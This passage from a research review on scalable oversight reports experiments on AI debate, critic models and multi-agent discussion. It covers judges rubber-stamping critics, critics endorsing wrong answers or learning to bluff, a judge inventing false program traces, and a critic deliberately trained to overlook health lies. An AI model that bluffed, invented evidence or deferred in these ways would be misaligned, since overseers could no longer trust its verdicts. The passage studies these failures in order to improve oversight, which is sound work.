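| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 25.1% | 23.6% | 23.7% | 22.6% |

After one critique, every judge made about as many mistakes as its critic. This was a large improvement for the first three judges, but not for the gpt-oss judge, which had been more accurate than its critic to begin with.

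Most of the improvement over consultancy came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. The critic's statement also raised Opus 4.5's acceptance of correct puzzle solutions by 33 points. When it saw only the answer, Opus 4.5 was too quick to reject solutions it could not have found itself. A critic's agreement can therefore be as informative as its objections, at least when the critic is free to withhold it.

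Extra text alone does not explain the gains. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with its own solution on two of the code pairings. The stronger judge did no better than with one consultant, and the weaker judge did worse.

### A better critic and a judge that does its own work

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold:

1. The critic classifies answers more accurately than the judge can from the answer alone.
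2. The judge treats the critique as a claim to verify, and does not merely summarise it as testimony.

A critic can find checking answers easier than solving problems and still not help its judge. All five of the stronger models found checking easier, solving 60–74% of the problems and classifying 76–91% of the answers correctly, but two of them did not help their judges.

To measure the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input or rederiving the puzzle's rule from the examples.

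| Critic / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge checked programs 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time when a critic had already given an opinion. The small Qwen judge also checked less often with a critic, though the drop was smaller.

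No person checked Opus's labels, and each figure for code rests on 51 to 89 transcripts. The drop for gpt-oss is still far larger than the sampling error of 10 to 13 points. A harder problem is that both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so these data can't show whether a gpt-oss judge that checked more would have gained anything from a critic no better than itself, or whether a better critic would have helped a judge that does not check.

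One code problem shows what the successful judges did with a critique. The task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or to report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below n. When the judge saw the answer alone, it traced the sample inputs and one other easy case, which all worked, and passed the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge rederived it, then made up a test that neither debater had used, with n = 3 and s = 3. The program should have reported that no such tree exists, because the minimum for three nodes is 5, but it built a tree with a sum of 5.

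In one puzzle, the critic raised a valid objection to a grid and then dropped it. The Opus judge returned to the objection, confirmed it against all five worked examples and rejected the grid, which had 165 wrong cells. A judge that only summarised the critic's final position would have missed the error.

### When the judge has to supply the counterexample

The original prompt for the code judge set a strict evidence rule that the judge had to enforce on itself. Under it, the judge was supposed to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defence, and reject a program only on the basis of a specific input with a wrong output. When in doubt, it was supposed to lean towards accepting the program.

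With Qwen3.5-35B, the rule led to invented evidence. In one debate about a correct program, both debaters agreed that it was correct and accurately described how it worked. The judge still claimed that the program corrupted a list by writing to position −1, which in Python means the last element. The line directly above prevents that write. The judge then traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

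Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and had the judge assess the same transcripts again. Its macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score in debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. About half of debate's apparent advantage had come from a prompt that made the judge worse when it had no critic. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because it began returning verdicts the software could not read. These results therefore don't favor strict or lenient wording in general. They do support having a program run the input that a judge or critic claims is fatal, since this would have refuted both of the judge's traces.

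Debate also helps less when the judge is stronger. With Qwen3.5-122B as both critic and judge, the judge did better on its own, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell to 3.3 points under the original prompt and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 points under the simpler one.

### Critics that approve too much

Critics not trained to win made few false objections. In Elasky and colleagues' counts, the false objection rate on the puzzles was about 1% for Gemini and 3% for Opus. On code it was 4% for gpt-oss-120B, 5% for Qwen3.5-122B and 16% for Qwen3.5-35B. The same critics endorsed between 22% (Gemini) and 53% (gpt-oss-120B) of the wrong answers they saw.

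In 85–100% of the mistaken endorsements that Claude Opus reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. On a puzzle, for instance, the critic would confirm that the grid followed the proposer's rule without checking whether the rule was right. The judges made the same mistake in at least 89% of the cases where they accepted a wrong grid. On code, judges often ran only the test cases that the proposer or critic had already included in the transcript.

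False objections were probably rarer on puzzles because an invented rule has to agree with several worked examples, whereas a false trace of a program looks much like a true one to anyone who doesn't run the program. Critics still sometimes persisted in the few false objections they made on puzzles. In one case, the Opus critic worked out the right rule and the right row of cells, then misread the proposer's identical row, claiming it had a 7 where the proposer had written a 6. The proposer quoted the row back, but the critic repeated the objection, which a string match would have shown to be false.

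The prompt said these critics could win by agreeing with a correct solution and would lose by objecting to one the judge accepted, which gave them a reason to be careful. Instructions did not keep Kenton and colleagues' critic honest in training, so the low false objection rates describe only untrained critics. An evidence rule for them should do less to prevent invented faults and more to make them look for real ones.

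### One critique or a whole debate

Nearly all of the debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. In the weakest pairing, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without making the judge more accurate. A full debate between the Gemini models cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for a single critique.

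This result applies to critics that mostly aim to be correct. Replies are probably worth including when the critic has learned to bluff, as they were with Kenton and colleagues' weak judge.

Elasky and colleagues draw some advice from the transcripts that they have not yet tested. Critics should earn reward for falsifiable checks, not for disagreement itself. For code, such a check could be a real counterexample or a trace of the program against the specification. For puzzles, it could be a cell or an alternative rule that the judge can compare with the examples. The critic should also state which premise would change the verdict. Before deciding, judges could name the check that best separates the critic's account from the proposer's. Anyone planning to use debate could first label a small sample of the intended tasks and see whether the critic outperforms the judge on it.

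The first recommendation is close to an evidence rule, but it leaves the checking to the judge. The recommendation would have changed little for the gpt-oss judge, which passed the grid program even though the transcript already contained a sound counterexample.

### Does the measure flatter debate?

*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives a rewritten account of the experiments from June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) and adds mathematics. Julian Michael, whose own experiments used assigned sides, raised two serious objections to this account.

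Macro-F1 favours a judge that divides its verdicts evenly, and consultancy makes judges lean towards acceptance. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them but only about 0.40 when it accepts nine in ten. Debate could therefore score higher than consultancy simply because its judges accept fewer answers.

In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score on the code problems if they accepted answers as often as the real judges did. The random debate judge would score 0.498 and the random consultancy judge 0.487, a difference of 1 point, while the measured difference was 14. They also used Youden's J, which adds the share of correct answers accepted to the share of wrong answers rejected and subtracts 1. Any random judge has an expected J of 0, whatever its acceptance rate. Debate's advantage on J was significant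 for five of the eight pairings, the same five that had improved on macro-F1, and all five also gained in plain accuracy.

| Task and models | Macro-F1, answer alone | One critique | Full debate | Change in accuracy from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
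| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +1.5 (not significant) |

The reply answers the objection, though the mathematics results depend on the baseline. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better in debate than in consultancy, but only as well as when it saw the answer alone. The consultant's defence had misled the judge, and debate only corrected for that. Compared with showing the judge the answer alone, debate clearly helps on the puzzles and in one code pairing, and helps a little in one mathematics pairing.

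In mathematics, it is also hard to tell whether a critic has checked anything, so the May paper left the subject out. In one trial, the whole solution depended on the claim that a linear sequence maximises a certain ratio. The critic accepted this claim without checking it, but was still scored as correct because the final number was right.

Wrong labels can distort results more than the choice of measure does. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, debate appeared to make judges accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty specifications and tests. One task describes a range of dates that includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but its test is written to expect nine. Both debaters produced ten, and the judge's acceptance was scored as an error. Their review,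 done mostly by models, found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

### Is a critic that may agree still an adversary?

Michael also objected that a critic free to agree is not an adversary, and that the protocol resembles a grader with an elaborate prompt. He argued that scalable oversight has to work when the models are trying to win, so that is the case to test.

Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are collaborative and plan to train models in both kinds of game. In their reward scheme, the debaters win or lose when they disagree. When they agree, they get nothing, unless the judge finds them both wrong, in which case both lose. If the gains and losses are equal and the judge accepts any correct answer that the critic has endorsed, bluffing is worthwhile only if it fools the judge more than half the time. In Kenton and colleagues' game, bluffing was worthwhile if it did any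 better than conceding. The new scheme is a clear improvement in theory, but no training run has tested it, and a gullible enough judge would still make bluffing worthwhile.

A forum post on debates about images, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, also argues for letting both debaters propose the same answer, provided criticism carries a penalty. It recommends training the judge as well, on exactly the quantity the protocol should produce.

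Michael is right that these experiments do not test his case. They show only that an untrained critic can pass useful information to a weaker judge.

### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, checking a critique might be easier still. Recursive self-critique, a 2025 proposal, relies on this assumption. When a supervisor cannot assess an answer, it assesses a critique of the answer or, if that is also too hard, a critique of the critique, and so on. Any evidence rule that leaves the checking to a weak judge relies on the same assumption.

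The experiments with free critics allow a partial test. If critiques were much easier to judge than answers, a judge should accept good critiques, reject bad ones, and end up more accurate than the critic. In these experiments, judges were only about as accurate as their critics.

Elasky and colleagues also found that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for the gpt-oss judge, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the small Qwen judge. They suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges rubber-stamping a critic that happens to be better than they are, even though the prompts tell them to verify.

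That may be too harsh. A judge that copied every critique would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, so these judges resisted many wrong critiques. Critics also tend to be wrong on hard questions, where a judge would do badly with no critic at all. But the figures do make the high verification rates less reassuring, because those rates cover only correct verdicts. A judge that follows a correct critic through a derivation will look diligent whether or not it would have noticed a mistake.

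The best evidence in favour comes from Qwen3.5-122B judging answers by a copy of itself. A critique by another copy raised its macro-F1 from 0.801 to 0.847, though critic and judge were equally able. This suggests that reading a critique was easier for it than finding the fault unaided, but the answer was also examined twice instead of once, and a second independent attempt might have helped as much. A fair test of recursive self-critique would compare each extra level with the same amount of work spent on the answer itself, and would report how often the last reader overturns a wrong critique.

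All these judges came from the same model family as their critics. Models from the same family may understand each other's arguments unusually well but may also share blind spots, so a judge from another company could do better or worse.

### People as judges

People seem to gain more from debate than models do when the subject is unfamiliar. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten subjects in science and technology. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

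Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. In the condition where participants judged the debated statements themselves, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Judging from the percentages, the debate condition had about 92 people, so the improvement is a net change of 15 answers. That change within the group is statistically significant. The gap between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy is less certain, because samples of this size often differ by that much by chance. And 57.6% is a poor rate for a supervisor choosing between two statements. Judges were right more often when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and deliberation groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time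 overall and 75.0% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which about a quarter of them did.

Debate did not consistently help model judges. When the prompt gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a significant drop), and the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the prompt gave the judges a true or false starting belief, debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o but not Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

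The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. The larger models had probably seen the facts in training, and their initial accuracy left little room for improvement. A debate could give the human judges new information, but it could mostly only persuade these models to accept or reject what they already knew. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and also note that experts did not verify the statements.

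Adding human judges improved accuracy when they voted separately. Weighting their votes by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. Requiring copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus through discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

These debates were free-form, with no verified quotations or tests, and one side always had to defend a falsehood. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kind of debate.

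### Checking a system that is usually right

Most people who check an AI system's answer know that the system is usually right, and this affects how they read the evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Confirmation Bias*, using 106 British freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. The model was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

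Half the participants also received six research questions from the same model to help them test its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half. Both groups would have done as well by accepting every answer.

Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer, and one wrote that there was no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". They had looked for support, found some, and treated the lack of a refutation as further support.

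The guidance was partly to blame. For the questions the model had answered incorrectly, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it wrote were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A current model would probably write better ones, but even then, a list of topics to look into is weak evidence because it does not tell the reader what result would prove the answer wrong. A critic that names the passage or case that contradicts the answer saves the reader from having to find it, and gives a reader who expects the answer to be right a specific reason to doubt it.

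Recchia and colleagues also warn against measuring oversight by accuracy alone. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered incorrectly. One explanation is that participants answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

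Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right. Together they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%, better than either would alone, even though the person has checked none of the model's answers. On questions where the person knows nothing, which are the ones scalable oversight is for, the pair is as accurate as the model alone. An experiment on evidence should therefore report how often judges reject the model's wrong answers to questions they could not have answered themselves.

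## How critics and debaters agree too early

A critic can make the same mistake as the people in Recchia and colleagues' study, agreeing with an answer because it expected the answer to be right and found nothing against it. Most of the evidence on agreeing too early comes from group discussion, a different practice also called debate, in which models read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. No model is assigned to find faults.

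The judge in a debate can still reject an answer that both models accept. The reward may also discourage agreement. Kenton and colleagues' critic almost stopped conceding because it earned whatever the proposer failed to win. Results from group discussion therefore apply best to critics that are free to agree and gain little by objecting, such as the untrained critics Elasky and colleagues studied.

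### Routes to early agreement

The simplest cause is deference, where a model gives up its answer because others disagree. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small Qwen model judged answers and then criticised one another's verdicts. When the copies disagreed at first, the one with the correct verdict gave it up in 35–40% of cases.

Models can also agree without any discussion because they share a blind spot. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. Before any discussion, all five copies agreed on 3,852 of them, and the reported accuracies imply that about one in seven of these unanimous answers was wrong.

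A critic may also accept the proposer's framing of the problem and check only whether the answer follows from it. Most of Elasky and colleagues' critics did this when they endorsed wrong answers.

If the reward penalizes failed objections heavily enough, a critic that suspects a fault but is unsure of it can expect a higher reward from conceding than from objecting.

### Counting lost answers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) introduced the disagreement collapse rate in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. Among questions where the models disagree at first and at least one is right, it is the share that end with at least one model wrong. They tested groups of two or three models, built from Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, over five rounds.

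Two copies of Llama answering common-sense questions had a collapse rate of 86%, which fell to 41% when a Qwen judge chose between their answers. The 86% figure overstates premature convergence, because a pair that is still arguing at the end also counts as a collapse. The 41% figure is only modestly better than the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random. With three models, adding a judge raised the collapse rate in most groups, although accuracy usually improved slightly.

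Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement. Across their common-sense experiments, models that abandoned correct answers more often also scored higher for echoing others (a correlation of 0.90). But GPT-5-mini assigned those scores and was told to look for answers changed to match other agents, so the two measures partly count the same behavior.

A collapse rate also leaves out the wrong answers that discussion corrects. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of one model answer each question and then discuss it for three rounds. They counted collapses, where a correct initial majority became wrong, and corrections, where a wrong one became correct. In one set of 200 questions, a GLM-4.6 panel had 6 collapses and 5 corrections, so its accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% even though 11 verdicts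 changed.

Across 6,925 discussions there were 253 collapses, 149 of which began in the first round. In the 6,525 discussions among open models, ignoring the discussion and keeping the initial majority would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. This would be worthwhile only if a collapse did at least 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction. Someone who thinks approving wrong answers is especially harmful in training might accept that ratio, but the figures come from particular models. On a separate set of discussions with many collapses, discarding the discussion whenever the majority changed in the first round prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections.

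### Persuasion, conformity and second thoughts

A model can change its answer because of evidence or because of pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a correct answer when a user objects without giving new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) proposes a similar test for groups, in which agents should change position based on the validity of the arguments, regardless of how confident the speakers are or how many there are.

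Researchers also need to know how many answers would have changed without debate. Hao and colleagues took the questions on which the five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and had each copy answer again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer. Each copy reconsidered alone in the first condition, saw the other copies' answers in the second, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third. This gave 5,200 cases, each pairing one copy with one question.

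In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer with no information about the other copies. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the copy had kept its answer when alone and then adopted another copy's answer after seeing it. Of the copies that kept their answer when alone, 29% conformed. A further 487 changed their answer only when they could read the other copies' reasoning.

| When the copy changed | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong |
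|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Each row leaves out the cases counted in the rows above it, so the table does not show that giving reasoning is worse than giving none. It does show that conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. But accuracy depended heavily on how many of the answers a copy saw were correct. In a follow-up with constructed answers, copies were right 14% of the time when one of the four answers they saw was correct, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were.

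Discussion improved the group's verdict no more than private reconsideration did. Majority voting was 76.2% accurate at first and 77.35% accurate after either private reconsideration or a full exchange of reasoning, though the exchange used 57% more tokens.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared discussion with two controls, using teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. In the discussion condition, each copy read the other nine copies' responses. In the controls, each copy either revised alone or read solutions to unrelated problems. On hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 58.8% accurate with discussion, 61.0% alone, and 63.2% with the irrelevant solutions. Discussion lowered accuracy even though it raised the average share of copies giving the most common answer from 73.0% to 83.5%.

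On the same problems, copies of another model, Ministral-3-8B, abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading the other copies' output, but the team's agreement fell. The extra text seems to have confused the model, so losing correct answers is not always a sign of conformity.

Li, Liu and Yuen's results are more favorable to discussion. In twelve comparisons, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when a tied vote counted as wrong. When they gave ties partial credit, the difference shrank to between −1.6 and +0.4 points. Much of discussion's advantage came from breaking ties, which helps a group that has to vote but matters less when a judge can choose between two positions.

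A model's stated reasons are not conclusive evidence that it was persuaded, because it may write them after it has already decided on an answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) describes a test that forces a model to answer before it writes any reasoning of its own. Among the answers that Qwen3.5-9B changed during discussion, 65.4% were already fixed before it wrote any reasoning, compared with 22.3% of those it changed while reflecting alone.

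*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, after scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. It also decoded the models' internal activity as they answered. In three of four models, when the model gave the peers' wrong answer, it still represented the original intermediate step (here, Spain) more strongly than an unrelated alternative. This suggests that a model can state agreement without discarding the premise behind its first answer, though it does not show that the model still treated Madrid as the correct answer.

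### A critic trained to defer

All these models began the discussion with whatever habits they had learned in earlier training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues gave a critic a known tendency to defer and measured how quickly further training removed it.

The proposer was a fixed model that lied on half of a set of multiple-choice questions and told the truth on the rest. The critic, Llama 3.1 8B, had to agree or disagree with each answer. Brown and colleagues first prompted the critic to be uncritical of health claims, then trained it on the resulting responses without the prompt. After this training, it caught 8% of lies about health, down from 56%. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly on its own, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the lies it missed.

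In the next stage, a correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one usually earned 0. The exception was agreement with a lie about health, which the judge penalised only with probability c. The expected rewards for a health lie were therefore:

- 1 for disagreeing
- 1 − c for agreeing

Brown and colleagues tried c values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Disagreeing was always better, but with c = 0.1 the advantage was only 0.1.

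Even with the perfect judge (c = 1), the critic lost its habit of deferring slowly. About four fifths of the way through training, it caught 58% of the lies, roughly its level before it learned to defer. After 6,380 steps it caught 74% and was still improving, while a critic that had never learned to defer had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap between the two critics grew steadily as the judge became weaker. Two language models used as judges had an effect about the same as, or slightly weaker than, that of artificial judges that caught as many lies.

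Critics are hard to train to disagree partly because training can reinforce disagreement only if it sometimes occurs. If a critic disagrees in 8% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no disagreement about half the time. Brown and colleagues chose a training algorithm that still learns from groups in which every attempt fails, so a standard algorithm might have learned more slowly. They could not tell how much of the weaker judges' effect came from the smaller penalty and how much from its randomness.

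Training on other topics may not help either. In a second experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model to answer wrongly on every topic, then had it debate itself with instructions to keep answering wrongly on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training set. The model recovered much more slowly on health because progress on other subjects no longer carried over. This happened even though the judges penalised its attempts to answer wrongly and the two debaters agreed less often on health than elsewhere. When half the questions were about health, the model recovered equally fast on health and other topics. A critic that defers on a rare topic might therefore keep doing so while its overall record improves.

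The experiments used small models with artificial habits, and the judge never rewarded a false objection. They show that deference can persist despite training that penalises it, but do not show how often ordinary critics become deferential.

### When only objections need evidence

A rule that requires evidence only from objectors makes objecting harder than agreeing. For example, a hypothetical critic reads 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. It suspects a fault in 80 of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones, but it can produce evidence that passes the check for only 50 of those 80 and 2 of those 20. It concedes every answer it cannot object to.

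| | No evidence required | Evidence required to object |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to wrong answers | 80 | 50 |
| Objections to correct answers | 20 | 2 |
| Concessions to wrong answers | 20 | 50 |
| Concessions to correct answers | 80 | 98 |
| Share of conceded answers that are wrong | 20% | 34% |

Requiring critics to support their objections with evidence makes those objections much more reliable, but it makes their agreement less reliable. A judge who treats agreement as a good sign would therefore approve more wrong answers, even though the critic's own estimates of which answers are wrong have not changed.

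The effect may be welcome for a critic trained to win. If it objects to all 200 answers without the rule, its objections don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 148 concessions are an improvement even if 50 are mistaken. The danger is greater for untrained critics, which already endorse too many wrong answers. A critic might also learn during training to stop searching whenever evidence is hard to find, and Brown and colleagues' results suggest that this habit could be slow to reverse.

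No published experiment appears to compare how often critics concede with and without an evidence rule that applies only to objections, so it is a prediction that critics agree sooner under such a rule. Working designs already treat objections and agreement differently. The system described in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) requires conclusive evidence to find that a requirement is violated, but accepts limited evidence to find that it holds. It avoids the worst consequence of this difference by recording an inconclusive refutation as a failed check instead of a pass.

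### Independent verdicts first

Collecting verdicts before any discussion is the remedy with the best evidence. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether programs were correct, first independently and then over three rounds of discussion. Unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%.

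The initial disagreements had been useful as warnings of error. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and the vote was split on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the vote was unanimous on all of them. In one case, a judge that had found a real bug withdrew its finding because most of the others thought the program was correct.

Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests, to see whether outside evidence could still change the verdict. This corrected the verdict on two programs when done before the discussion but changed none when done afterwards, because one vote cannot overturn a large majority. That result is partly due to the voting rule, and a judge free to overrule the panel could still act on a failing test. But after the discussion, the votes no longer show which programs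 to test.

The figures cover 291 of the original 600 programs. Shu dropped the rest, which were disproportionately disputed, because at least one judge gave an unreadable verdict at some point. Asking the judges to look again without seeing any other verdict produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. A protocol therefore has to save each judge's first verdict, because keeping the judges apart while they revise does not preserve their disagreement.

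Another reason to collect critiques independently is that speaking order can affect whose answer the models adopt. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes discussions among three models, one of which had received false information. The others adopted that model's answer in 0–17% of cases when it spoke first and in 24–62% when it spoke last.

A critic could give an independent first verdict by reading the answer and committing to an assessment before seeing the proposer's defence. It should probably keep that assessment in view, because when Ni and Zou hid a small model's own earlier answer from it, the share of questions on which it gave in to its peers rose from 8% to 89%. The lost corrections that Li, Liu and Yuen reported are a good reason to let the critic revise its verdict, provided the judge sees both versions. Nobody appears to have tested this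 arrangement with a critic and a judge.

Independent critiques cannot expose an error that every critic makes. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) argues that discussion among similar, cooperative models creates too little adversarial pressure, and recommends using diverse models. Diverse models may raise more objections at the start, but the models on Shu's panel came from seven companies and still converged in one round.

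### Assigned dissent

A protocol can also guarantee disagreement by assigning a participant to dissent. Yao and colleagues tried a mild form of this with eight prompts, ranging from a "peacemaker" that maximises agreement to a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree. They tested every combination of prompts for pairs of models.

Prompting both members of a pair to be peacemakers generally hurt performance, but even the best combinations of personality prompts helped little. On common-sense questions, two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0% and 83.9% with the prompts and 83.6% without them. When Qwen was paired with Llama, the best of 81 combinations scored 82.1%, about one point above the same pair without the prompts but below the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone. Picking the best of so many combinations would also produce some gain by chance. Yao and colleagues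 recommend mixing the two personalities, although the best Qwen-Llama pair on these questions consisted of two troublemakers.

Stronger assigned opposition, as in debates where one side must attack the right answer, rules out early agreement but brings back manufactured objections. It also removes the information a genuine concession would provide. A compromise would assign the critic to search for a fault but let it report that it found none. Combined with a rule requiring evidence, this would not reward the critic for staying silent or for inventing faults. No experiment appears to have tested this combination.

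### Evidence for changing an answer

Another remedy puts the burden of proof on whoever changes position. *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) told models to look for flaws in one another's reasoning and to change their answers only on a clear indication that their own were wrong. After one round, this raised average accuracy under majority voting from 54.1% to 55.7%.

Cui and colleagues improved accuracy more by changing how the group reached its decision. Their scoring rule counts every answer given during the discussion and gives extra weight to answers that models switch to, assuming that a model switches because it has found a better one. With this rule, accuracy was 61.4% under the ordinary prompt and 64.4% under the stricter one. The assumption may not hold in other settings. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares a single model's labels with a panel's on three datasets.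 Where the two differed, the panel's label was correct 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of the time.

The stricter prompt also made weak models too rigid to switch to correct reasoning on some mathematics problems, and the ordinary prompt did better on logic and knowledge questions. Hao and colleagues found something similar when they gave a prompt encouraging independence to the copies most likely to adopt another's answer. It reduced harmful and helpful changes alike, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When they used the known answers to select only copies that were right at first, the same prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points among those at highest risk, which suggests that an instruction to resist pressure works well when someone already knows who is right.

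Neither experiment used a program to check the reasons for changes of mind, and unchecked reasons are easy to supply. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a wrong answer from one peer in cases chosen because the model seemed susceptible. It adopted the bare answer 64% of the time, and 87% when a plausible but false explanation came with it. The explanation also raised the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 20% to 37%, and Qwen3-Plus, from 23% to 54%. A rule that accepts any specific explanation could therefore make bad changes of mind look justified. A stricter rule would require a failing test or a verified quotation before a critic withdrew its objection, but this remains untested.

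### A record of checks for a concession

The most direct way to fix the asymmetry is to require evidence for agreement as well. A critic usually cannot prove that an answer has no faults, but it can list what it checked. For the grid program, the critic might have to list several inputs, including n = 0, and the expected output for each before it could concede. A computer could then run the program on those inputs, and the mismatch at n = 0 would block the concession.

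*Agent-as-a-Verifier* comes close to this. Each check ends as "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" or "failed" and comes with a witness that someone else can replay, so passes are documented as thoroughly as refutations. *PRIME* (2026) describes an agent that may report a conclusion only if its recorded checks satisfy requirements fixed before the first check. Fixing the requirements in advance would stop a critic from choosing checks to suit a conclusion it had already reached. In the hypothetical example, the critic would also have to leave its 48 unsupported suspicions unresolved instead of conceding.

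*TRACE* (2026) argues for giving weight to such a record rather than to the agreement, because models trained on overlapping data are likely to agree for the same wrong reasons. But a record can also be wrong. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers and links each criticism to entries in a log. Two people checked 120 of its points and found that the log supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the paper. Typical mistakes were numbers read from the wrong row of a table and explanations that the paper never gave. An auditor who checked only whether the conclusions followed from the log would have missed most of the errors.

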